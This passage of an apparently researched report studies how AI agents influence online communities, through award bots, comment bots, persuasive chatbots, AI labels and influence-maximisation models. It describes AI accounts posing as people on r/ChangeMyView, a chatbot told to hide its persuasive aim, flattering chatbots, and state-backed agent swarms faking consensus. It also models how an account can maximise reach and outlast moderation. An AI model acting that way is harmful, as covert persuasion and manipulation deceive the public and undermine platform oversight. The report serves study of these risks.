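The bot's lottery awards seemed to backfire, as recipients made fewer contributions than the group without awards (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the award had no effect. With eight kinds of award, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one p-value will fall below the usual limit of 0.05 by luck. The correction Oda and colleagues originally planned would require the smallest of the eight p-values to be below about 0.006, and neither result meets that threshold. Recipients of a person's praise for moral integrity seemed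 to get more votes on their later posts, but that result is also not significant after correction.

Awards may still have an effect that the experiment missed. Activity on Reddit comes in bursts, so a small effect could easily go undetected in groups of 270, as Oda and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier Reddit experiment with a larger sample found that anonymous awards encouraged people to contribute. Some recipients may also never have seen the award. And the message made only a general request, "Keep it up!", whereas the aNobii account named a person to add. General encouragement may be a poor way to steer people, whether it comes from a human or a machine.

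### Comments from a platform's own bot

CommentRobot, Weibo's own comment bot, has had a clearer effect. Its name identifies it as a bot, and it uses a language model to write public comments under users' posts. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) describes a study by Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov of more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024. Posts that received a comment from the bot got 23% more comments and 11% more likes. The extra discussion was often between people rather than with the bot. However, the users who wrote those posts did not start posting more.

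The main comparison covered posts whose authors had tagged the bot to ask for a comment. The bot answered about 40% of these posts and was more likely to answer less active users, so the posts it answered may have differed from the rest. Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov adjusted for many such differences, and the effect remained when they compared posts by the same user. Their randomised online experiment with 348 active Weibo users also supported the findings. However, one of their checks relies on moments when so many people tagged the bot that it could answer fewer of them. That check implies an increase many times larger than 23%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

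An agent that people know is a machine can evidently help determine which posts they discuss, even if it has no followers and argues for nothing. For a post that would otherwise have received ten comments, a 23% increase is about two more. But CommentRobot had a place reserved by its operator and an invitation from the author, and an unknown account commenting on its own initiative would have neither.

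*When Influencers Delegate Replies* studied AI agents that answer comments on behalf of influencers on a major social media platform. It compared changes in behaviour between users who received such a reply and users who did not. Receiving a reply led users to comment more on the influencer's later posts, including sponsored ones, and to repost more.

The increase was larger among loyal followers and when the influencer had rarely replied to anyone before. This suggests that people valued attention from somebody they had already chosen to follow, even through a machine. An agent that acts on its own behalf can't rely on a relationship like this, so the result probably overstates what an empty-profile agent could achieve by replying to strangers.

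### Arguments added to a discussion

An agent can also change what people say to one another. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) placed a bot in ten-minute chats where groups of four or five paid participants from the UK discussed whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the chat with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts, picked one that nobody had mentioned, and asked whether the group had considered it.

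The first experiment, with 1,786 people, called the bot either "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". The second, with 2,611, added two versions whose names disclosed that it was an AI. The researchers counted how many different arguments from the list people used, leaving out the bot's own messages. These are the results of the second experiment:

| Name shown in the chat | Different arguments per group | Effect on each participant, in standard deviations |
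|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.01 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | 0.06 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | 0.15 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | 0.23 |

Only the two moderators had a clear effect on individual participants. The AI moderator made three suggestions, and its groups used 1.2 more arguments than groups without a bot. Some of the extra arguments may have been the bot's own, and its messages may have prompted people to think of others.

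Vuk and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions of the bot with and without an AI label. The label may still matter, since the moderator's estimated effect was about a third smaller with it. The bot's role seems to have mattered at least as much. In both experiments, an unlabelled bot had a larger effect as a moderator than as an ordinary participant, perhaps because people expect a moderator to direct the discussion. The site also highlighted moderators' messages in orange, which may explain part of the difference by making them easier to notice.

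In the second experiment, people in groups with a bot felt that participants had less equal chances to contribute, although comments were spread no less evenly among them than before. People in groups with either moderator also found the discussion less representative. Some participants may have seen the bot's suggestions as interruptions, because it chose them at random from the missing arguments, regardless of how they fitted the conversation.

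These experiments measured participants' actions, not their opinions, and someone may repeat an argument to reject it. Participants were also paid, which gave them a reason to keep talking that ordinary forum members don't have.

### What an AI label does to persuasion

In 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100 (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Each person then read a message written by a language model and rated the policy again. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

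Opinions moved towards the message by 9.74 points on average. Messages labelled as AI-written moved opinions only 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). They moved opinions about one point less than messages labelled as human-written, a difference that could easily be chance. This was a fair test of the label, because nearly 95% of people who saw it believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no author guessed that the message came from an AI. However, the label described the AI as an expert, and a warning that a machine of unknown quality had written the text might have had more effect. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

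Conversation gives a machine more opportunity to persuade, since it can answer objections. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot used facts and evidence and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The experiment took place in July 2026, just before the EU's AI Act began to require chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI.

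One group saw no label, and support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. A second group saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and support rose by 13.1 points. Support rose by only 6.3 points in the third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

The plain label had so little effect partly because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about declared agents than about labels, because people's stated opinions moved towards the chatbot's position even though they knew what it was. Learning what the chatbot was trying to do made them more resistant and led them to judge the campaign behind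 it more harshly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier experiment by Boissin and others in which a chatbot was about as persuasive when people believed it was human.

Neither experiment had a control group that answered the questions twice without seeing an argument, so some of the 9.74 or 12.6 points may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This affects the comparison between labels much less, because everyone had the same reason to please the researchers.

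Both teams also chose policies on which people were likely to change their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took theirs from an earlier study in which AI had produced relatively large shifts, and Gallegos and colleagues avoided polarising subjects. A community that has argued about the same question for years would probably shift less.

Telling people about a chatbot's aims may not always protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain AI label had no measurable effect. Banners that warned about the flattery reduced people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. The chatbots' different aims may explain why a warning worked better in one experiment than in the other. People who learn that a campaign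 is trying to change their minds have a reason to resist, but they may be less inclined to resist a machine that agrees with them.

### Labels that do change the response

AI labels reduce belief more when they are on pictures than when they are on arguments. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that a label on a post with an AI-generated image lowered belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the post by 0.15 and 0.11. A photograph persuades people largely because they take it as a record of something that happened, and an AI label undermines that. Readers can still judge an argument on its merits after learning that a machine wrote it.

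But *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that written public health messages were less credible when an organisation said at the start that it had used AI, and that readers retained 17% less of the information. When the organisation revealed this only afterwards, readers lost trust in the organisation. An account that hides that it is a machine may therefore keep people's attention for longer but lose more of their trust if they find out.

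An AI label can also make an agent less persuasive than it would be if it posed as a trusted kind of person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports that a chatbot weakened such beliefs even when people knew it was an AI, but less than when it posed as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People found the labelled version less neutral. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers removed participants who saw through the disguise, and those who remained in the human-label group may have been unusually trusting.

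In all of these experiments, people had agreed to take part. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could continue the survey, and the researchers note that the targets of a real campaign could ignore it. If 2% of a community's members held such a conversation and each moved by 12.6 points, the community's average would move by only about 0.25 points, not counting any influence the members had on one another. Disclosure could greatly reduce an agent's influence even if its arguments remained just as persuasive, because Oda and colleagues' awards suggest that people are less willing to talk to a bot.

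### Interaction without influence on Moltbook

Cha and colleagues found in 2010 that popularity and influence often differed on Twitter. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents on Moltbook changed what they wrote in response to votes or to one another. Even direct interaction seems to have had little effect.

The study used software that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each agent, it compared one batch of posts with the next to see whether the later posts were more like the earlier posts with the most votes than those with the fewest. The results were almost identical when the votes were shuffled at random, so the agents were evidently not learning from what had been popular.

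In the second test, Li and colleagues compared posts that an agent had commented on with the agent's own posts from before and after the comment. On average, the agent's later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than one would expect from a random post published the same day.

Li and colleagues also looked for lasting leaders by calculating each agent's PageRank every day from who had commented on whom. PageRank gives an account more weight if it receives attention from accounts that themselves receive a lot. A few agents dominated at first, but their share fell sharply within days, and different agents held the top positions on different days. When the researchers posted questions asking who the influential users were, the replies didn't agree, and some referred to users or posts that didn't exist. Upvotes, by contrast, went overwhelmingly to a tiny group of accounts,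 so an agent could receive a great many upvotes without becoming a lasting centre of discussion.

The tests might miss an agent that changed its position without changing the subject, because this kind of software can score two posts as very similar even when they take opposite sides on the same question. The tests also don't show whether agents persuaded each other within a single thread. They are good evidence that agents didn't drift towards the topics and style of what they read, but weaker evidence that no agent changed its position.

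The results also seem to conflict with laboratory findings that language models readily follow a majority. This may be because an experiment puts the majority's view directly into the model's prompt, whereas an agent on Moltbook may write its next post without any record of the discussion it joined the day before. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared social memory.

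Moltbook is a forum of agents, which makes it weak evidence about people. People remember who was kind to them, care about their reputation and return favours, whereas few of Moltbook's agents returned even a comment. If such habits help an account gain influence, results from Moltbook would understate how far an agent could steer a human community. The forum isn't clean evidence about autonomous agents either. *The Moltbook Illusion* found signs of human influence on many accounts, although Li and colleagues treat the forum as a society without people.

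### Accounts that pose as people

Covert accounts can draw on a life story, which a declared agent lacks. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, outside researchers ran AI accounts that debated members without disclosing that they were AI. The researchers stopped after an ethical backlash, and Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments. The accounts adopted a personal identity or appealed to the other person's in more than two thirds of the comments, and claimed some kind of authority in nearly all of them.

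The comments show how the accounts tried to persuade readers, but not how many they persuaded or whether an openly labelled account would have done worse. In the paid experiments, factual arguments shifted people's views even when they knew a machine had written them. A human identity may therefore help an account more in getting people to consider its arguments than in persuading them, although no experiment has directly compared these two effects in a live community.

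Campaigns run by AI agents have since reached the major platforms. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* summarised a *New York Times* investigation in September 2026 that described thousands of fake accounts run by groups with Chinese and Iranian state backing and by two private Israeli firms. American officials called this one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

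One of the firms, IntelEye, had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked. Its agents commented on posts to increase engagement, but its co-founder said the comments were not very successful. He described the project as defensive research and denied that the company ran influence campaigns, so he had a reason to play down the project's effect. A separate operation linked to Russia used ChatGPT to build a convincing but fake research institute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, its posts reached few people.

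Another Russian campaign, Storm-1516, did win attention, with the help of human influencers. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), the researchers Warren and Linvill describe tracking 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used about him before, such as "Cartier" in a story about his wife's jewellery. The researchers counted posts on X that mentioned both him and the word, and found that a story made up, on average, about 8% of all conversation about him in the following week.

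That is a large share for a fabricated story, but it measures only attention. The keyword count includes posts that mock or correct the story as well as posts from people who believe it. Linvill argues that such campaigns can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs, because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they think. The count doesn't measure any such influence on politicians' decisions either.

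### The dispute over AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could make covert campaigns far more effective. They describe a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal in varied voices and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Their main concern is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and a swarm could make one operator's view look like that of many independent people.

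Some people wait for several others to adopt before they do, and they would count a single declared agent once at most, however often it posts. They might count a hundred convincing personas as a hundred adopters. The experiments on AI labels did not test this effect, because each participant saw only one message or talked to only one chatbot. Their finding that disclosure reduces an agent's persuasive power only a little therefore can't be used to predict what a hidden swarm would gain from concealment.

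Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional on how platforms and governments respond. They also acknowledge that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the operation's content, so the average user in that group saw about 230 times as much of it as the average user outside it. Most people saw almost none, so the result is weak evidence about what heavy exposure across a whole community would do.

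DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), which summarises a talk by Jacob Shapiro, says that people often overstate the impact of such campaigns, and that there is little evidence of major effects or of language models amplifying propaganda. Shapiro gave the talk almost a year before the reports of campaigns run entirely by agents.

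Simulations can't settle whether people follow an agent they know is a machine. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) ran campaigns with up to 100,000 simulated agents and recorded changes in their beliefs, but those beliefs were variables the researcher had configured.

How much AI would help a campaign depends on why earlier ones achieved so little. Schroeder and colleagues point to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI largely removes. If the main obstacle was that few people outside a small group saw the posts, cheaper writing would help only where a platform's rules gave the new accounts an audience. The paid experiments found shifts of 10 or so points, but on subjects chosen because people could be persuaded about them. If the people who saw the earlier campaigns' posts already had firm opinions, those shifts would be a poor guide to what more exposure could achieve.

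## Rebuilding the model for attention that is earned

The influence maximisation model can't predict anything without a map of who reads whom. An account that gets its audience from notices or rankings barely appears on that map. How much this matters depends on how many readers the platform sends to the account compared with how many the account has of its own.

Suppose a community has 10,000 members. Anyone who sees an agent's post has a 1% chance of acting on it, and each adopter wins R = 0.3 further adopters on average. The branching estimate, D / (1 − R), gives these totals, not counting the agent:

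| Who sees the post once | Direct adopters | Total adopters |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's 10 followers | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| A hub's 500 followers | 5 | 7 |
| 3,000 people, through the site's feed | 30 | 43 |

Moving the agent from an ordinary position to the hub's multiplies the result by 50. The feed produces six times the hub's result, even for an account with no followers.

An account like this breaks seven assumptions of the original model. Researchers have found ways to drop most of them, but doing so sometimes means losing the guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best result.

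| Assumption | Greedy guarantee without it |
|---|---|
| Ideas travel only along links | Survives if outside exposure doesn't depend on success |
| The network is fixed | Survives if a planner adds the links, but not if followers attract followers |
| A planner can choose any member as a seed | Fails, though other algorithms have guarantees |
| Each contact gets one try | Survives if later tries work no better than earlier ones |
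| Adoption is permanent | Survives |
| The source doesn't matter | Survives if trust in the source stays fixed |
| Nobody intervenes | Survives if intervention doesn't depend on success |

### Exposure from outside the network

Myers, Zhu and Leskovec (2012), in *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks*, let information reach people without passing along a link. In their model, everyone who posts a web link exposes each follower to it once, after a random delay. Other exposures come from outside the network, at a rate that changes over time but is the same for everybody. After the x-th exposure, a person posts the link with probability

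η(x) = (ρ₁ / ρ₂) × x × e^(1 − x/ρ₂).

Here ρ₁ is the highest probability the person ever reaches, and ρ₂ is the number of the exposure at which it occurs. The chance that someone has posted the link after n exposures is

1 − (1 − η(1)) × (1 − η(2)) × … × (1 − η(n)).

The researchers fitted this model to 18,186 web links that at least 50 people posted on Twitter in January 2011. They couldn't observe outside exposures, so they inferred them from who posted each link and when. On average, 29% of exposures came from outside the network. Among news articles, the share was 47% for politics and 18% for entertainment. The first few people to post a link had heard of it almost entirely from outside the network.

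Myers and colleagues were thinking of newspapers and television, but their model also fits a platform's recommendations because these don't arrive through follow links. The main difference is that a feed shows a post only to selected users, whereas the outside source in their model reaches everyone at the same rate.

To choose seeds in such a network, we can add the platform to the map as an extra member who is active from the start, with an arrow to everybody who might see the post. We can still flip all the coins in advance, so the seeds still have diminishing returns. Greedy selection therefore guarantees about 63% of the best possible gain beyond what the platform achieves alone. If the platform alone produces 43 adopters and the best ten seeds would raise that to 143, greedy selection reaches at least 106.

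The guarantee requires that later exposures work no better than earlier ones. In the Twitter data, the probability most often peaked at the first exposure (ρ₂ = 1) and then fell, which meets this condition. But the average ρ₂ for news articles was 3.2. If the probability peaks at the third exposure, the second is 43% more effective than the first, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### When the audience depends on success

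A feed that ranks posts by popularity shows a post to more people once others have responded to it. Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 simulation combines sharing with this kind of feed. How the feed increases a post's reach as it gets more responses determines whether the greedy guarantee still holds.

Suppose that each time somebody acts on the post, the site shows it to 20 more members chosen at random. If each showing has a 1% chance of winning an adopter, each adopter brings in an average of 0.2 more people, and R rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The guarantee still holds because the extra showings work like extra arrows leading out of each adopter.

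With a cut-off, however, returns can increase, and the guarantee then fails. Suppose the site shows the post to 3,000 strangers only if at least five of the account's own followers act on it. An account with 250 followers has an 11% chance of reaching the cut-off, and one with 500 has a 56% chance. Including strangers, the expected number of adopters is about 8 for the smaller account and 31 for the larger. Two accounts with 250 followers each would therefore gain far more adopters by promoting the same post than they would in total by acting alone.

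Unless P = NP, no fast method can come anywhere near the best result on every site with a cut-off. The same limit applies to Kempe and colleagues' model with fixed thresholds.

### A network that gains links

The original model fixes the links and chooses the seeds. *Recommending links through influence maximization* (D'Angelo, Severini and Velaj, 2017) instead fixes a set of seeds A and looks for up to k new links from those seeds to other members that would increase the spread most. This resembles a platform that can suggest an account to people who don't yet read it.

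New links provably have diminishing returns in the independent cascade model, because the argument about coins flipped in advance works for links as well as for seeds. Greedy selection of links therefore has the usual guarantee of reaching at least about 63% of the optimum. Guaranteeing more than about 82% is NP-hard, even for a single seed.

*Recommending Links to Maximize the Influence in Social Networks* (Corò, D'Angelo and Velaj, 2019) proved the same guarantee for the linear threshold model. It also reported simulations on 13 real networks, which chose 0.1% of members at random as seeds and added up to two links per seed. In a network of 7,115 Wikipedia users, about 14 new links raised the expected number of active members from 10 to 333 in the independent cascade model, and from 9 to 121 in the linear threshold model. *Link Recommendation to Augment Influence Diffusion with Provable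 Guarantees* (Chen, Song and Tang, 2024) later presented a faster algorithm for the independent cascade model with nearly the same guarantee.

These gains are probably larger than a real platform could achieve. Every recommended link formed in the simulations, whereas real users ignore most suggestions. In the linear threshold runs, a new link could take up to a quarter of the reader's attention, far more than most newcomers could expect. Random seeds also tend to start in poor positions, so they have a lot to gain. Still, the results suggest that a few well-chosen recommendations could matter more than the account's original place in the network.

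An agent can't create these links by itself, because the reader has to decide to follow it. Que and colleagues call the resulting task the follow-back problem. An agent that nobody follows contacts members one at a time, and each contact may or may not bring a follower. The chance of success is

g × (1 + βφ),

where g measures how readily that person follows strangers, φ is the number of accounts the person reads that already follow the agent, and β measures how much each of those shared contacts helps. In their Twitter data, one more shared contact multiplied the odds of a follow by about 1.3.

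The network now changes each time someone follows the agent. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 10% chance of following the agent, Ben reads Ana, and β is 0.3. If the agent contacts Ben first, the expected number of followers is 0.2. If it contacts Ana first, Ben's chance rises slightly and the expected number is 0.203. Que and colleagues prove that if the network has no loops and the agent wants everyone as a follower, it should contact each person only after everyone that person reads. When Ana and Ben read each other, no order can do this for both, so the researchers use integer programming, a general method for optimising yes-or-no choices.

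Contacting either person alone brings 0.1 followers, but contacting both in the better order brings 0.203, which is more than the sum. Returns therefore increase, so the proof behind the greedy guarantee doesn't apply. The effect is tiny with one shared contact, but it grows as the agent becomes better known.

### First adopters nobody picked

Influence maximisation assumes that a planner can seed any member, but in the 10,000-member example, the 30 people who act on the post after seeing it in the feed select themselves, and they may not be typical. In Que and colleagues' data, people were more likely to follow back if they followed many accounts and had few followers. If the 30 have small audiences and each wins an average of only 0.1 further people, while later adopters win 0.3 as before, the total falls from 43 to about 34.

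A planner who can reach only some members faces a similar difficulty, because a small sample rarely includes a hub. The sample's contacts are more likely to include one, because people's friends have, on average, at least as many friends as they do. This is called the friendship paradox. If one person has links to nine others who have no other links, the ten people have 1.8 links on average. But if we pick one of them at random and then pick one of that person's contacts at random, the contact has 8.2 links on average. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), a review, reports that seeding the contacts of random members, instead of the members themselves, reaches influential people more often and needs no map of the whole network.

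*Adaptive Seeding in Social Networks* (Seeman and Singer, 2013) turns this idea into a two-stage problem. The planner first spends part of a budget on members within reach. Each of their contacts then becomes available with some probability, and the planner spends the rest of the budget on the best of the available contacts. If every member is within reach from the start, this is the original seeding problem.

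Choosing the first-stage members greedily no longer has a guarantee, because two people can be more useful together than separately. Seeman and Singer give an example in which adding either of two people to a group gains nothing, but adding both gains one more adopter. Their alternative algorithm achieves about 6% of the best result. *Locally adaptive optimization* raises this to about 40%.

Adaptive seeding still requires someone to choose which members to target. It suits an operator who watches which members respond and then decides what to do next, but not a crawler like the one on aNobii, which visited everyone it could find.

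### Thirty showings instead of one

The independent cascade model allows only one try per contact, but the aNobii crawler visited the same users repeatedly, and a feed can show people the same account every day. If the tries are independent, n tries that each succeed with probability p are equivalent to a single try with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. We can use that as the probability on the link between two accounts, and the greedy algorithm's approximation guarantee still holds.

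If the feed shows the post to the same 3,000 people on 30 days, and each showing has an independent 1% chance of getting a person to act on it, about 780 of them (26%) do. Their sharing brings the total to about 1,100, or 11% of the community.

This figure is too high, partly because it ignores the fact that some of the people adopters contact have already acted. The total falls to about 1,070 if adopters' contacts are scattered at random, and to about 990 if they are all among the same 3,000 people.

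Independence is a much bigger problem. Somebody who has ignored a post 20 times is probably not interested, and another showing is unlikely to have the same chance as the first. Different assumptions about how people respond to repetition give very different totals:

| Response to 30 showings | Total adopters |
|---|---|
| Each showing has an independent 1% chance | 1,100 |
| The chance peaks at 1% on the third showing, then falls | 330 |
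| 5% of people have a 20% chance each time, and the rest never act | 210 |
| The chance is 1% on the first showing, then falls | 110 |
| Only the first showing counts | 43 |

The rows with a peak use Myers and colleagues' exposure curve. The row with a receptive 5% does not assume any fatigue. One showing still wins 30 people directly, but 30 showings can never win more than the 150 who are open to the idea. In the last row, people listen only once. Kempe and colleagues show that the greedy guarantee holds in this case.

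The Twitter data suggest that people tire quickly, since their response most often peaked at the first exposure. The data also suggest that 1% is optimistic, since the most common peak probability was about 0.05%, even though the study included only links that at least 50 people had posted. At that rate, one showing to 3,000 people would directly win over about 1.5 of them.

### Adopters who stop

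People can give up a habit, and an agent that keeps returning may win them back. Kempe and colleagues model this by making a copy of every member for each time step. Ben's copy for Tuesday gets a new random threshold and becomes active if the combined influence of the people he reads who were active on Monday reaches it, whatever Ben did before. For 10,000 members over 30 days, the new map has 300,000 points. No point ever has to switch from active to inactive, because Ben's copies for Monday and Tuesday are separate points.

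The planner now chooses whom to activate and when, to maximise the total number of days members are active. The greedy guarantee still holds on this larger map. But an agent that promotes the habit every day for 30 days uses 30 interventions instead of one, so a persistent account no longer counts as a single seed.

Lapses also limit what a feed can achieve by continuing for longer. If a feed gains 43 people a day, including those gained through sharing, and each keeps the habit for ten days on average, the number of active people levels off at about 430, however many months the feed continues. The attention-share formula is a better guide for opinions that change gradually.

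### Who the source is

The original model can allow for distrust of machines, because every arrow has its own probability. If people are half as likely to act on a post when they know a machine wrote it, the feed's total falls from 43 to about 21. This assumes members share the idea with one another as readily as before, since Dev may copy Chloe's reading diary without knowing where she got the idea. If the machine's involvement also halves R, the total falls to about 18.

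The guarantee holds as long as these probabilities stay fixed, but they can change with the account's reputation. Aiello and colleagues argue that popularity made their crawler more persuasive. If so, each new follower makes the next person easier to persuade, and returns can increase. If people instead become less responsive each time they hear from the account, returns still diminish.

*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) models platforms where nobody knows for certain which accounts are human. People and AI agents can respond differently to what others do, but the model treats influence from a person and from a machine the same way. It is therefore a better fit for accounts whose nature is hidden than for openly labelled ones.

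### When somebody intervenes

Moderators can suspend an account, and members can block it. How much a suspension achieves depends on how people respond to repetition. If each of the 30 showings has an independent 1% chance, suspending the account after three days cuts the total from about 1,100 to 127. If the chance is highest at the first showing and then falls, the suspension only cuts the total from about 106 to 91, because most people who would ever act have already acted. A suspension also doesn't stop earlier adopters from passing the idea on.

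If the suspension date is random and unrelated to the account's success, the greedy guarantee still holds, because we can average over the possible dates. But moderators usually react to what they see. An extra seed might bring ten adopters but also enough complaints for the site to remove the post before the feed shows it to 3,000 people. The extra seed then lowers the total number of adopters, which violates the guarantee's condition that adding a seed never reduces the total.

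Moderators have to solve an optimisation problem too, limiting the spread with as few changes as possible. D'Angelo and colleagues' review of earlier work describes algorithms with guarantees for deleting links in the linear threshold model, and a greedy method with no proven guarantee for deleting them in independent cascades. Changing the probabilities on links is closer to what a site does when it makes an account more or less visible. That problem is NP-hard, and its returns neither consistently diminish nor consistently increase.

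### What the original model still explains

Even when a platform supplies the audience, the original model describes what happens after people first see the post. Of the 43 adopters in the example, 30 respond to the feed and 13 to other members. An operator who knew the size of the feed's audience would still need an estimate of R to tell whether the idea would stop at 30 people or spread through most of the community.

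The model also provides a baseline. It predicts 0.14 adopters for an account with ten followers, so if the account gains 43, almost all of them are due to the platform. This comparison is only as accurate as the estimates of the activation probability and R, which researchers often take from records of who acted after whom.

Such records can make adoptions caused by the platform look like sharing between members. Myers and colleagues simulated a process that infected Twitter users at random. By the time it had reached 10% of them, about 30% of the infections looked as if they had spread from one user to another, because the newly infected user happened to have a neighbour who was already infected. Suppose each member of the 10,000-member community reads 20 others at random and nobody influences anybody. If 30 independent showings lead 780 people to adopt, about half of them will already be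 reading an earlier adopter when they do. Crediting those cases to sharing would overestimate R and underestimate the platform's contribution.

An experiment can avoid this mistake, but only if it accounts for sharing between the groups it compares. Suppose the site shows the post to a random half of the 10,000 members. About 50 of them adopt directly, and sharing adds about 21 more adopters, spread evenly over both halves. The half that saw the post has 50 more adopters than the other, which suggests that showing it to everybody would produce 100. The true figure is 143, because sharing also produced adopters in the half that wasn't shown the post, and the comparison leaves out the effect of sharing when it subtracts one half from the other.

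Overman and colleagues address this problem by comparing many groups that differ in how much of the intervention they received and in what share of their accounts are probably human. From the groups' average behaviour over time, they estimate how people would act if every account received the intervention and if none did. The method needs a reasonable estimate of the probability that each account is human, but not a map of the network. On a simulated platform where language models played both the people and the bots, the method recovered the true effect accurately.
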